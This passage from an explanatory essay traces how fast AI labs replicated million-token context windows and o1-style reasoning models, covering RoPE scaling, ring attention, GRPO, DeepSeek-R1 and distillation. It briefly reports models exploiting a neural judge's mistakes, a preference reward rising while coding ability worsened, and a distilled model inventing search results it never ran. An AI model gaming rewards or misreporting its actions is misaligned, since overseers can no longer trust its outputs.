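They tackled a problem caused by dividing every position by the same number, which slows the fast hands too much. If the window grows eightfold, the fastest hand turns 7 degrees per token instead of 57, and the model has trouble telling which of two neighbouring words came first. Peng and colleagues put the practical limit at about eightfold, although Meta had reported good results at sixteenfold.

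Bloc97's first remedy, NTK-aware scaling, takes its name from the neural tangent kernel, a theory that helps explain which patterns networks learn easily. It leaves the positions alone and replaces the 10,000 in the RoPE formula with

10000 × s^(d/(d−2)),

where s is how many times longer the new window is. For a window four times as long, this gives about 40,900. The fastest hand then keeps its old speed, the slowest turns at exactly a quarter of it, and the others fall in between.

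YaRN treats each hand according to r, the number of full circles it makes within the original window. For LLaMA models, a hand that makes more than 32 circles keeps its speed, because it mostly tells the model about nearby words. A hand that makes less than one circle slows down by the full factor s, as in position interpolation. For the rest, the new speed is

θ′ = (1 − γ) θ/s + γθ, where γ = (r − 1)/31.

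If a hand makes 16.5 circles and the window grows sixteenfold, γ is one half and the hand keeps about 53% of its speed. YaRN also multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows with s (about 1.6 for a sixteenfold extension), which concentrates attention on the best matches. Peng and colleagues used YaRN to extend Llama 2's window to 128,000 tokens with less than 0.1% as much data as its pretraining used.

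Large companies quickly adopted this work, which began as forum posts by hobbyists. Alibaba used emozilla's variant in Qwen 7B. Meta's Code Llama raised the RoPE base from 10,000 to a million. Peng and colleagues regard this as NTK-aware scaling under another name, though Meta may have thought of it independently. DeepSeek later used YaRN in V3, and OpenAI used it in gpt-oss.

### Ring attention and the first million-token models

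Better position encodings do nothing about memory. Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel (2023), in *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context*, spread a single text over many chips, which pass data around a ring:

1. Each chip takes one block of the text and calculates its queries, keys and values.
2. It compares its queries with the keys it holds. At the same time, it sends those keys and their values to the next chip and receives another block's from the previous one.
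3. It repeats this until every block has gone all the way round.

The chips can process the blocks in any order, because each chip can add up its partial results at the end and get exactly the same answer as ordinary attention. The transfers cost no extra time if the calculation takes longer than they do, which requires

c ≥ F / B,

where c is the number of tokens in a block, F is the number of operations a chip does per second, and B is the number of bytes per second it can send to its neighbour. For A100 chips in one server, c has to be about 1,000 tokens. Over the slower links between servers, it has to be about 25,000. On 32 A100s, ring attention raised the longest text on which the researchers could train a 7-billion-parameter model from 128,000 tokens to about 4 million. The number of comparisons still grows with the square of the length, so someone has to pay for that.

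*World Model on Million-Length Video And Language With Blockwise RingAttention* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2024), from the same Berkeley group, used the method to extend Llama 2 7B's window from 4,000 tokens to a million in five stages. The text training took 241 hours on Google chips roughly equivalent to 225 A100s. If an A100 rents for $2 an hour, that would cost a bit over $100,000.

The Berkeley group posted its paper on 13 February 2024. Two days later, Google (2024) announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, also with a window of a million tokens. The Berkeley group can't have been following Google, since its training runs, including those on video, add up to about 19 days. Google's team could have read the ring attention paper, public since October, but Google hasn't said whether it used anything similar. Google has named some of the people responsible. According to Gartenberg (2024), in *What is a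 long context window?*, Google planned for 128,000 tokens until the researcher Nikolay Savinov suggested a million, and several innovations then built on one another.

Savinov's ambition may have mattered a lot inside Google, but a million-token model would have existed that week without him. But the Berkeley model was small and far weaker than Gemini, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 39% to 35% as its context window grew.

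The Berkeley group also had ties to the AI industry. Matei Zaharia co-founded Databricks, Pieter Abbeel had worked at OpenAI, and Google had given the group access to the chips. Kaiokendev's work is much better evidence about how scarce capable researchers are.

### Who released what, and when

Going by release dates, the leading laboratories took very different amounts of time to match one another.

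| Public release | Model | Window in tokens | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Claude (Anthropic) | 100,000 | Customers |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 128,000 | Customers |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 (Anthropic) | 200,000 | Customers |
| February 2024 | Large World Model (Berkeley) | 1 million | Free download |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 1 million | Private preview, with 128,000 as standard |
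| March 2024 | Claude 3 (Anthropic) | 200,000 | Customers |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | 10 million | Free download |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 1 million | Customers |
| August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 1 million | Larger customers, in a public test |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1 million | Customers, in a public test |

Anthropic's *Introducing 100K Context Windows* (2023) announced an increase from 9,000 tokens to 100,000. OpenAI passed that six months later, and Anthropic retook the lead about two weeks after that by doubling its window. In *Introducing Claude 2.1*, the software developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote that Claude had lost "one of its key differentiators" and now had it back. Anthropic could hardly have developed the longer window in two weeks, so the work must have been well advanced when OpenAI made its announcement.

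In China, Moonshot AI launched its chatbot Kimi in October 2023 with a limit of 200,000 Chinese characters. It began testing a limit of 2 million in March 2024, a month after Gemini 1.5. Characters and tokens don't convert exactly, but the new limit was in the same range as Google's window.

*Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* announced OpenAI's first million-token models 14 months after Google's preview. Anthropic took 18 months to offer such a window generally. But in March 2024, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), it had said that all three Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens and that it might offer this to selected customers. Anthropic's lag behind Google was therefore 18 months if measured by general availability, or 18 days if measured by when it said it had the capability.

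### Advertised and usable length

A model may accept a million tokens without using them well. The usual test in 2024 was the "needle in a haystack", in which the tester hides one odd fact in a long text and asks the model about it. Pichai and Hassabis report in *Our next-generation model* that Gemini 1.5 Pro found the fact 99% of the time in texts of up to a million tokens.

The needle-in-a-haystack test is easy, and developers can train for it. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model only on ordinary conversations, it found 31% of the needles, compared with 96% when questions about long documents made up 30% of the fine-tuning data. Their million-token model found single needles almost perfectly, but when they hid four facts and asked for two, it was right only 69% of the time at its full context length.

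Harder tests in 2025 showed the same weakness in much better models. OpenAI's test fills a long conversation with nearly identical requests, such as several for poems about tapirs, and asks the model to return the third poem. The Decoder reported that GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 80% to around 50% at the full window. In NoLiMa, the question and the hidden fact share no keywords. The fact might be that someone lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be who has been to Dresden. At 32,000 tokens, most of the models scored less than half as well as they did on short texts, according to *The Memory Problem*. Lockwood, in *long context*, quotes a report from the software company Chroma, which found that the performance of 18 models became "increasingly unreliable as input length grows".

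In January 2025 Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool Aider, wrote that every model seemed to get confused beyond about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. By his standard, no lab had a usable million-token window for coding nearly a year after Google announced one.

Models have since improved. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a version of OpenAI's test with eight nearly identical requests and a million tokens, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about four months earlier. Google had reported 26% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The gap is large, though the companies ran these tests themselves and may have used different settings.

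Anthropic scored at least 50% on this test before Google did, so if a match requires that score, the 18-month lag becomes a lead. Moving only the follower's date to when its window became usable wouldn't correct the lag, because the leader's window may not have been usable at first either.

### Why the followers were slow

OpenAI and Anthropic probably had a method for accepting a million tokens. Ring attention was public, and a university group had used it successfully on a modest budget. Anthropic also said it had the ability in March 2024, although outsiders couldn't check this.

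Chips are a better explanation, especially the chips needed to serve customers. Google makes its own chips, but it still kept the full window in private preview at first because it needed so much computation. When Anthropic offered its long window in 2025, it limited access to customers who had bought at least $400 of credit and doubled the input price from $3 to $6 per million tokens for prompts over 200,000 tokens. Willison points out that Google also doubles its input price for Gemini 2.5 Pro at that length.

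Few customers may have wanted a long window in 2024 anyway. Machel Reid, who worked on Gemini's, told Gartenberg that his first question on seeing it was "What do you even use this for?" In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4 now supports 1M tokens of context* advertised the window for programs of over 75,000 lines and for agents, models that carry out long tasks by using software tools hundreds of times. Such uses were rare when Gemini 1.5 came out. A company that was short of chips had good reason to use them for something else until its customers wanted long windows.

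So the long lags by release date are poor evidence that Google's researchers were hard to replace. If scarce know-how mattered, it was probably in getting models to use a long text well. No published method does this reliably. Anthropic says it worked on the "effective context window" but declined to reveal its techniques, according to *Anthropic's Claude AI model can now handle longer prompts*.

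## Reasoning models after OpenAI's o1

Reasoning models spread much faster than million-token context windows, which OpenAI and Anthropic took more than a year to offer after Google previewed one. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and kept most of the method secret. By the end of February 2025, six other developers had released reasoning models, and two of them had published their methods.

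### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

A chain of thought is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. Researchers had known since 2022 that asking a model for one improves its arithmetic and logic, and Willison's *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* describes o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. Earlier models had mostly learned to write such working by imitating text that people wrote. With o1, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever working succeeded. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 learned this way to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and give up on an approach that was failing.

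The gains were largest in mathematics. AIME is an American exam for strong high-school students, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved about a tenth of the 2024 problems, while o1 solved 74% in a single attempt. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 83%, and using a trained scorer to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%.

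OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's AIME accuracy. One shows accuracy rising steadily as the compute for reinforcement learning multiplies, and the other shows it rising as the model uses more compute to think about each question. The scaling laws behind GPT-3 had covered only training, but developers could now also get better answers from a finished model by letting it think for longer.

OpenAI withheld nearly everything else, including the model it started from, the learning algorithm, the training questions and how it scored the attempts. The compute axes on its graphs have no numbers. Users saw only a summary of each chain of thought. OpenAI's stated reasons for this included "competitive advantage", user experience and the wish to monitor reasoning it had not trained to look acceptable.

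Still, the announcement contained some valuable hints. It named large-scale reinforcement learning as the method, described the training as highly data-efficient and printed several complete example chains of thought. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, infers a good deal from these hints. It concludes that o1 has learned to explore within a single chain of thought and so doesn't use explicit search, in which a separate program explores many possible lines of reasoning and keeps the promising ones.

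By contrast, *Scaling of Search and Learning*, a December 2024 paper from Fudan University, included search as one of four key components in its roadmap for reproducing o1. Nobody outside OpenAI could be sure which view was right, but the first two developers to publish a full recipe did not use search.

### What was already public

Several of the ingredients had been public for months or years:

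- In March 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues published STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. A model writes out its reasoning on many questions, and the researchers fine-tune it on the attempts that reached the right answer, then repeat the process. When the model fails, they show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads there.
- In May 2023 Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, on process supervision, which means grading each step of the working. They trained a scorer on about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps. When it chose among many attempts at a maths problem, it picked a correct one 78% of the time, compared with 72% for a scorer trained only on final answers.
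- In February 2024 DeepSeek published *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced a cheap form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It raised a small model's score on a standard set of maths problems from 46.8% to 51.7%.
- In August 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues, at Berkeley and Google DeepMind, showed that on some problems a model given extra compute at answering time could beat one 14 times its size.

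None of these showed that rewarding a large model for right answers at a large enough scale would make it reason at length and check its own work. But anyone at a well-funded laboratory could have tried it, since most of the tools had been available for at least seven months. If other laboratories tried this before September 2024, they released nothing from it.

### Who followed, and when

The table shows the first reasoning models to appear in public. GPQA Diamond is a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly in a single attempt, and the models' developers reported nearly all of them.

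| Public release | Days after o1-preview | Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | – | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 44.6 | 73.3 |
| 20 November 2024 | 69 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 52.5 | 58.5 |
| 28 November 2024 | 77 | QwQ-32B-Preview (Alibaba) | 50.0 | 65.2 |
| 5 December 2024 | 84 | o1 (OpenAI), scores announced in September | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| 19 December 2024 | 98 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Google) | – | – |
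| 20 January 2025 | 130 | DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 |
| 20 January 2025 | 130 | Kimi k1.5 (Moonshot AI) | 77.5 | – |
| 21 January 2025 | 131 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, updated | 73.3 | 74.2 |
| 17 February 2025 | 158 | Grok 3 (xAI) | 83.9 | 80.2 |
| 24 February 2025 | 165 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 61.3 | 78.2 |

The lag depends heavily on the test. DeepSeek's preview beat o1-preview in mathematics after 69 days but was almost 15 points behind it in science. Google's update was the first model from another developer to beat o1-preview on both tests, after 131 days. Full o1, whose scores OpenAI announced on the same day as o1-preview's, was harder to match. Grok 3 was the first rival to beat it on both tests, after 158 days. Small differences in the AIME column mean little, because the 2024 exams have only 30 questions in total.

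R1 convinced people that DeepSeek had caught up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares it with the version of o1 that OpenAI offered from 17 December 2024, 34 days before R1 came out. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and o1 scored 79.2%, and the two were about equal in competitive programming. But on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, R1 scored 30% and o1 scored 47%. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers doesn't teach a model many new facts, so this gap is probably due more to differences between the underlying models than to one company understanding reasoning better.

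### How GRPO works

DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers, and a program gives answer i a reward r_i. The advantage of that answer is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

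Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a competition problem, the group size DeepSeek used. Four are right and get a reward of 1, and the other twelve get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. The rewards don't identify which steps were good, but over many thousands of questions, training reinforces approaches that often lead to right answers more than the rest.

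If the 16 answers are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. So the method works only if the model can already solve some of the problems some of the time.

A further rule keeps any one update from going too far. If ρ is how likely the updated model is to produce the answer, divided by how likely it was before, then the quantity that training tries to increase is

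min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With the common setting of ε = 0.2, a good answer earns no further credit once it has become 1.2 times as likely. A small penalty also discourages the model from drifting far from a recent copy of itself.

The older standard algorithm, PPO, trains a second network, usually of similar size, to predict the eventual reward from a half-finished answer. This takes a lot of computation, and the prediction is hard to make for long reasoning because the model may later revise what it wrote. GRPO uses the average reward of the group instead. When DeepSeek compared the two on maths problems, PPO did much worse at its default settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning. A laboratory without GRPO could therefore still have built a reasoning model, but with more computation and tuning.

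### The R1 recipe

In its first experiment, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to V3-Base, the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, with no examples of good reasoning to imitate. DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. Simple rules checked the format and the answer, comparing numbers for maths problems and running test cases for code. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because models learn to exploit a judge's mistakes.

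Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions and 512 answers. Accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew longer, though no one had asked for this, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and became common only after about 8,000 steps.

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use. It mixed English and Chinese, and its reasoning was hard to follow. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and added four stages:

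1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. Most came from R1-Zero's correct answers, which people and DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten in a more natural style.
2. It ran reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It had the resulting model answer many more questions, kept about 600,000 correct and readable answers, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
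4. It ran reinforcement learning again for 1,700 steps, and in the last 400 it also rewarded answers that a model of human preferences rated highly.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the preference rewards came last because reasoning skills are fragile at first, and only the earlier stages make them robust enough to withstand a less reliable reward. DeepSeek saw this danger in one run, when the preference reward kept rising while the model's programming got worse.

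The scores after each stage show what the extra work achieved. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to ordinary requests.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| R1 after stage 1 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 55.8 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| After stage 4 (final R1) | 79.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

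R1-Zero already had nearly all of R1's mathematical ability, and R1's four training stages mostly turned it into a product. R1-Zero also matched o1 on GPQA Diamond, with 75.8% against 75.7%, while the final R1 scored four points lower than R1-Zero. The essential part of the advance was therefore simple: a strong pretrained model, questions with checkable answers, and enough reinforcement learning.

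Simple methods can take a long time to find. DeepSeek also tried and dropped process supervision, which OpenAI had favoured in its 2023 paper, and Monte Carlo tree search, the search method behind Google DeepMind's Go-playing programs. DeepSeek knew from OpenAI's announcement that a solution existed and that it involved reinforcement learning, but it still had to run these experiments to find out what it could leave out.

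### Kimi k1.5

Moonshot AI reported Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Moonshot had also trained its model to write long chains of thought by rewarding correct final answers, without process supervision, tree search or a second network to predict rewards. The two models' scores were similar too. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, Kimi k1.5 scored 96.2% and R1 scored 97.3%.

Even the formulas are close. Moonshot's method also compares each answer with the average of its group, but leaves out the division by the standard deviation. For a group of 16, the two methods give these advantages:

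| Right answers out of 16 | GRPO, right / wrong | Kimi k1.5, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 / −0.26 | +0.94 / −0.06 |
| 4 | +1.73 / −0.58 | +0.75 / −0.25 |
| 8 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 |

Within a group, both methods weight right answers against wrong ones in the same ratio, but GRPO gives more weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

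The recipes differ in other ways. Moonshot fine-tuned its model on long chains of thought before any reinforcement learning, so it had no equivalent of R1-Zero. According to *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, it then added a second round of reinforcement learning to shorten the answers, because long ones took more compute to generate. It also used a model to judge whether two mathematical answers were equivalent, whereas DeepSeek mostly relied on rules. Kimi k1.5 could reason about images, while R1 handled only text. Despite these differences, someone who understood one recipe could have followed the other without much trouble.

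Neither team can have copied the other's report. DeepSeek had shown a preview model with visible chains of thought in November, but had not yet published its training method. R1 and Kimi k1.5 each replicated o1, but the two teams probably arrived at their shared recipe independently, working from OpenAI's announcement and the same public literature.

DeepSeek's R1 paper lists 18 core contributors and is unusually specific about who did what. Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo showed that rewarding final answers produces long chains of thought, and Junxiao Song proposed GRPO and introduced rule-based rewards for maths. That number of contributors is consistent with Zuckerberg's remark that a couple of dozen people are enough. But if all 18 had worked on something else, the world would still have had a published recipe for a reasoning model on 20 January 2025, because Moonshot also published one. The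 world would have lacked the weights, which Moonshot didn't release, and the striking result that R1-Zero needed no examples.

We can't say the same of OpenAI's team. Both companies started after OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, so we can learn from their agreement how hard o1 was to reproduce, but very little about how hard it was to think of.

Moonshot's work, like DeepSeek's earlier work, is evidence against the view that the pool of capable researchers is small. Moonshot was less than two years old, and neither company depended on well-known researchers from the leading American laboratories.

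### What it cost

In September 2025 DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed version of its paper in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). The reviewed version gives costs, training settings and details of the data that the January preprint had left out. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the costs were:

| Part of the work | Chip-hours | Cost |
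|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

DeepSeek's first estimate of R1's training cost was US$294,000, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. The figure covers only the reasoning stages that DeepSeek added to V3-Base, which added about 5% to the chip-hours already used for V3. It also excludes salaries and the preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model.

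The final runs were short as well as cheap. R1-Zero trained on 512 chips for about 198 hours, or just over eight days, and R1 took another 80 hours. Most of the 130 days between o1-preview and R1 must have gone on other work, such as experiments, preparing data and finishing V3, which DeepSeek released only on 26 December. DeepSeek had already shown in November, with its smaller preview model, that it could train a reasoning model. So R1's release date may partly reflect when DeepSeek had a good enough base model, and it could have learned the technique in much less than 130 days.

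Collecting the questions was not a great obstacle either. DeepSeek lists about 26,000 maths problems, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. Many were exam or competition questions, which other laboratories could also have collected. DeepSeek acknowledges in the paper that the web pages in V3's pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek denies R1's success depended on rivals' outputs.

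Epoch AI estimates that o1 took ten times as much total training compute as R1 (4 × 10^25 FLOP versus 4 × 10^24). The o1 figure, which Epoch calls a "speculative guesstimate", assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for training after pretraining. OpenAI has not confirmed either assumption.

Even if the estimates are right, we can learn little about reasoning from the tenfold gap. V3-Base used 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than four fifths of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. The gap mostly reflects DeepSeek's base model, which took much less compute to train. How much reinforcement learning OpenAI needed is unknown, and it also had to spend resources on whatever failed attempts came first. In September 2024,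 the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* that scaling up the system "must've been a substantial endeavor". That may well be true for OpenAI but not for the companies that followed it.

These costs suggest that compute does not decide how soon a laboratory catches up. Google had far more chips than DeepSeek or Alibaba but released its first reasoning model after both. Anthropic also had more chips than DeepSeek but came last in the table. Once a company had a strong base model, the extra step seems to have been cheap enough that the company's priorities and release plans mattered more than its budget.

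### Repeating R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights but not its training code or data, so others had to rebuild the method from the paper. Small demonstrations came within days. On 24 January 2025, Jiayi Pan and colleagues at Berkeley released TinyZero, which used the R1-Zero method to train a 3-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model learned to check its attempts and try again, and Pan put the cost at under $30.

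In February, Michael Luo and colleagues, also mostly at Berkeley, released DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning raised its AIME score from 28.9% to 43.1%, using about $4,500 of compute. They said it surpassed o1-preview, which they listed at 40%, but OpenAI reported 44.6% for that model. DeepScaleR started from a small model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, so it had most of its reasoning ability before the experiment began. By May, *QwenLong-L1* (2025), which applied reinforcement learning to questions about long documents, could cite several projects of this kind.

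The AI company Hugging Face announced a more ambitious project, Open-R1, on 28 January. It planned to rebuild the missing parts in three steps: training small models on R1's outputs, repeating the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and then combining the stages as DeepSeek had. The project quickly produced useful datasets and models of up to 32 billion parameters, most of them trained on R1's answers, but it did not produce an independently trained model of R1's size.

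*DAPO* (March 2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, was a better test of whether DeepSeek's paper was enough to reproduce its results. Qiying Yu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with which DeepSeek had reached 47% on AIME in one of its experiments. They got only 30% with plain GRPO and concluded that DeepSeek's paper had left out important details. They then found four changes that together raised the score to 50%, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used.

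Two of the changes follow from the formulas above. Yu and colleagues removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, since it learns nothing from them, and they raised the upper limit on how much more likely a good answer could become. Six months later, DeepSeek disclosed in the *Nature* version that it had set ε to 10, which allows answers to become 11 times as likely, and that this setting "plays a crucial role in training".

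The January paper left out some of the know-how that made R1 work, which was worth 17 points on AIME. But this slowed others only briefly. Another skilled group recovered the loss in two months, and no one has reported that it hired DeepSeek's staff.

### When the work really happened

All the lags so far are measured between public dates, but OpenAI had worked on the method for much longer. On 22 November 2023 Reuters reported that some OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery related to a project called Q*, which could solve maths problems at the level of grade-school students. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project had been renamed Strawberry, and Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* identifies Strawberry as o1. Lightman had led the May 2023 process-supervision paper, so some of the same people had probably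 worked on closely related problems for well over a year before o1's release.

The choice of dates changes the lag enormously:

| From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| First reports of Q*, 22 November 2023 | R1 and Kimi k1.5 | 425 days |
| First reports of Q*, 22 November 2023 | DeepSeek's preview | 364 days |
| Release of o1-preview | R1 and Kimi k1.5 | 130 days |
| Release of o1-preview | DeepSeek's preview | 69 days |
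| Release of full o1 | R1 and Kimi k1.5 | 46 days |

Of these figures, 364 days comes closest to the lag between internal dates, but it only approximates it. A system that solves grade-school problems is a long way from o1, so OpenAI probably reached o1's level well after November 2023, which would make the true lag shorter. DeepSeek must also have had its preview working some time before releasing it, which would shorten the lag further. But work on Q* had started before anyone reported it, which would lengthen the lag. Six months to a year seems a reasonable guess.

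Rivals heard about Q* ten months before OpenAI announced o1, so they knew OpenAI was excited about something to do with mathematical reasoning. This doesn't seem to have helped them much. In November 2023 Lambert made a sensible guess that Q* combined a tree search over reasoning steps with process supervision, but DeepSeek later tried both and abandoned them. People learned much more from OpenAI's announcement, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Google and Moonshot all released reasoning models within 130 days of it.

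The announcement may have saved other laboratories less than years, because base models were also improving. Reinforcement learning on final answers needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has only a 15% chance of containing a right answer (1 − 0.99^16). If it solves the problem 15% of the time, roughly V3-Base's average on AIME, the chance is 93%. A typical 2022 model would have learned almost nothing about such problems from the same experiment. Several laboratories had good enough models by late 2024, and some of them might have found the method within a year or so even if OpenAI had said nothing. The most likely is DeepSeek, which had been applying reinforcement learning to maths since at least February 2024.

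The shortest reported lag is about two weeks. Epoch AI relays a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic reimplemented reasoning models that soon after o1's announcement, and comments that this doesn't sound crazy. Anthropic has not confirmed the claim, and it's unclear what "reimplemented" would mean. A small model whose performance improved with more compute, as o1's did, would be much easier to produce than a rival to o1.

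The timing is possible, since R1-Zero's whole training run took little more than eight days. A laboratory would have needed a strong base model, working reinforcement learning software and a set of checkable problems ready on the day of the announcement, and Anthropic may have had all three. If the story is true, Anthropic was the first to follow OpenAI by internal dates, although it was the last of the six by release date, 165 days after o1-preview. Two weeks would be too short to develop the approach from nothing, so Anthropic would have developed most of it before OpenAI announced anything.

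## Training on a rival's outputs

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI say they matched o1 by training their models on problems with checkable answers. A laboratory can also catch up by distillation, which means training on a rival's outputs, without learning how the rival's method works. Using fast replication as evidence that key researchers are not scarce therefore requires knowing which laboratories caught up by distillation, and the companies involved rarely agree about that.

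### Copying text and copying probabilities

In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the model in training is the student. The simplest version has three steps:

1. The developer sends the teacher many questions and saves the answers.
2. It throws out the bad ones, such as maths solutions with the wrong result.
3. It fine-tunes the student on the rest, just as it would on text by people.

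At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability q to every possible next token. If the teacher wrote token y there, training reduces −log q(y), which makes the student more likely to write y in the same place.

The original method, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues at Google described in 2015, uses more information. The teacher also has a probability p for every possible token, and training reduces

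−Σ p(v) log q(v),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. Suppose the teacher gives "cat" 60%, "dog" 30% and "fox" 10%, and happens to write "cat". A student that learns from the text sees only "cat". A student that learns from the probabilities also sees that "dog" was half as likely and "fox" a sixth as likely.

Averaged over the teacher's random choices, the two quantities are equal, so the student could learn the same thing from enough text. But estimating that 60% to within five percentage points takes about 100 samples that continue the same preceding text, which rarely recurs in long answers, so the student learns more per answer from full probabilities. Only people who run the teacher themselves can get these, such as its developer or, if its weights are open, anyone who has downloaded it. Companies that sell access usually return just the text, perhaps with probabilities for a few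 likely tokens, so their rivals mostly have to learn from text.

### Distilling o1

In *O1 Replication Journey*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) openly distilled o1. The group, mostly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had first tried to reproduce o1 with a tree search that explored many solution paths and joined them into long solutions, including mistakes and corrections. In the second part of the project, posted on 25 November 2024, they instead prompted o1 to write long solutions to Olympiad-level problems, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a maths model from Alibaba, on tens of thousands of these solutions.

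| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 85.5% |
| o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller reasoning model | 21 of 30 | 90.0% |
| Distilled Qwen model | 13 of 30 | 87.2% |

The distilled model's score is better described as a match for o1-preview's. Huang and colleagues claim in their subtitle to surpass o1-preview, but a lead of one problem in 30 could easily be luck. At the time, OpenAI sold developers access only to o1-preview and o1-mini, and a caption in the paper suggests that o1-mini was the teacher. If so, the student solved 13 problems, compared with its teacher's 21. The paper also gives no AIME score for the Qwen model before distillation, so we can't tell how much training on o1's solutions improved it.

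By public dates, this match came 74 days after o1-preview, later than DeepSeek's preview model but before Alibaba's QwQ. It is almost no evidence of whether its makers could have built o1, but a list of replication lags would make all three look equally impressive.

In a second experiment, the student model learned o1's careful manner but gained no knowledge. The group trained a general Qwen model on 10,750 examples in English and Chinese, all from o1's work on maths. Three experts rated its answers to everyday questions, and the average score on one set rose from 77.2 to 87.2. Its score on SimpleQA, the test of factual recall, stayed at about 10%, and its answers sometimes included made-up results from searches it had not run.

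Huang and colleagues claim that many laboratories were distilling o1 without disclosing it, but their paper gives no evidence that any particular laboratory did so. To encourage openness, they scored seven replication attempts on a 100-point checklist of what the developers had disclosed. Their own two attempts got 76 and 79. The best of the others got 33, DeepSeek's preview model got 20, and a maths model from Moonshot got 16. A low score only means that a developer had published little at the time. DeepSeek published its whole recipe two months later.

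The paper also raises the concern that young researchers who rely on distillation won't learn to solve hard problems from first principles. If that's right, distillation can close the gap in benchmark scores without increasing the number of people who could invent the next method.

### How much a student keeps

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen models, using about 800,000 examples. Epoch AI lists the results:

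| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
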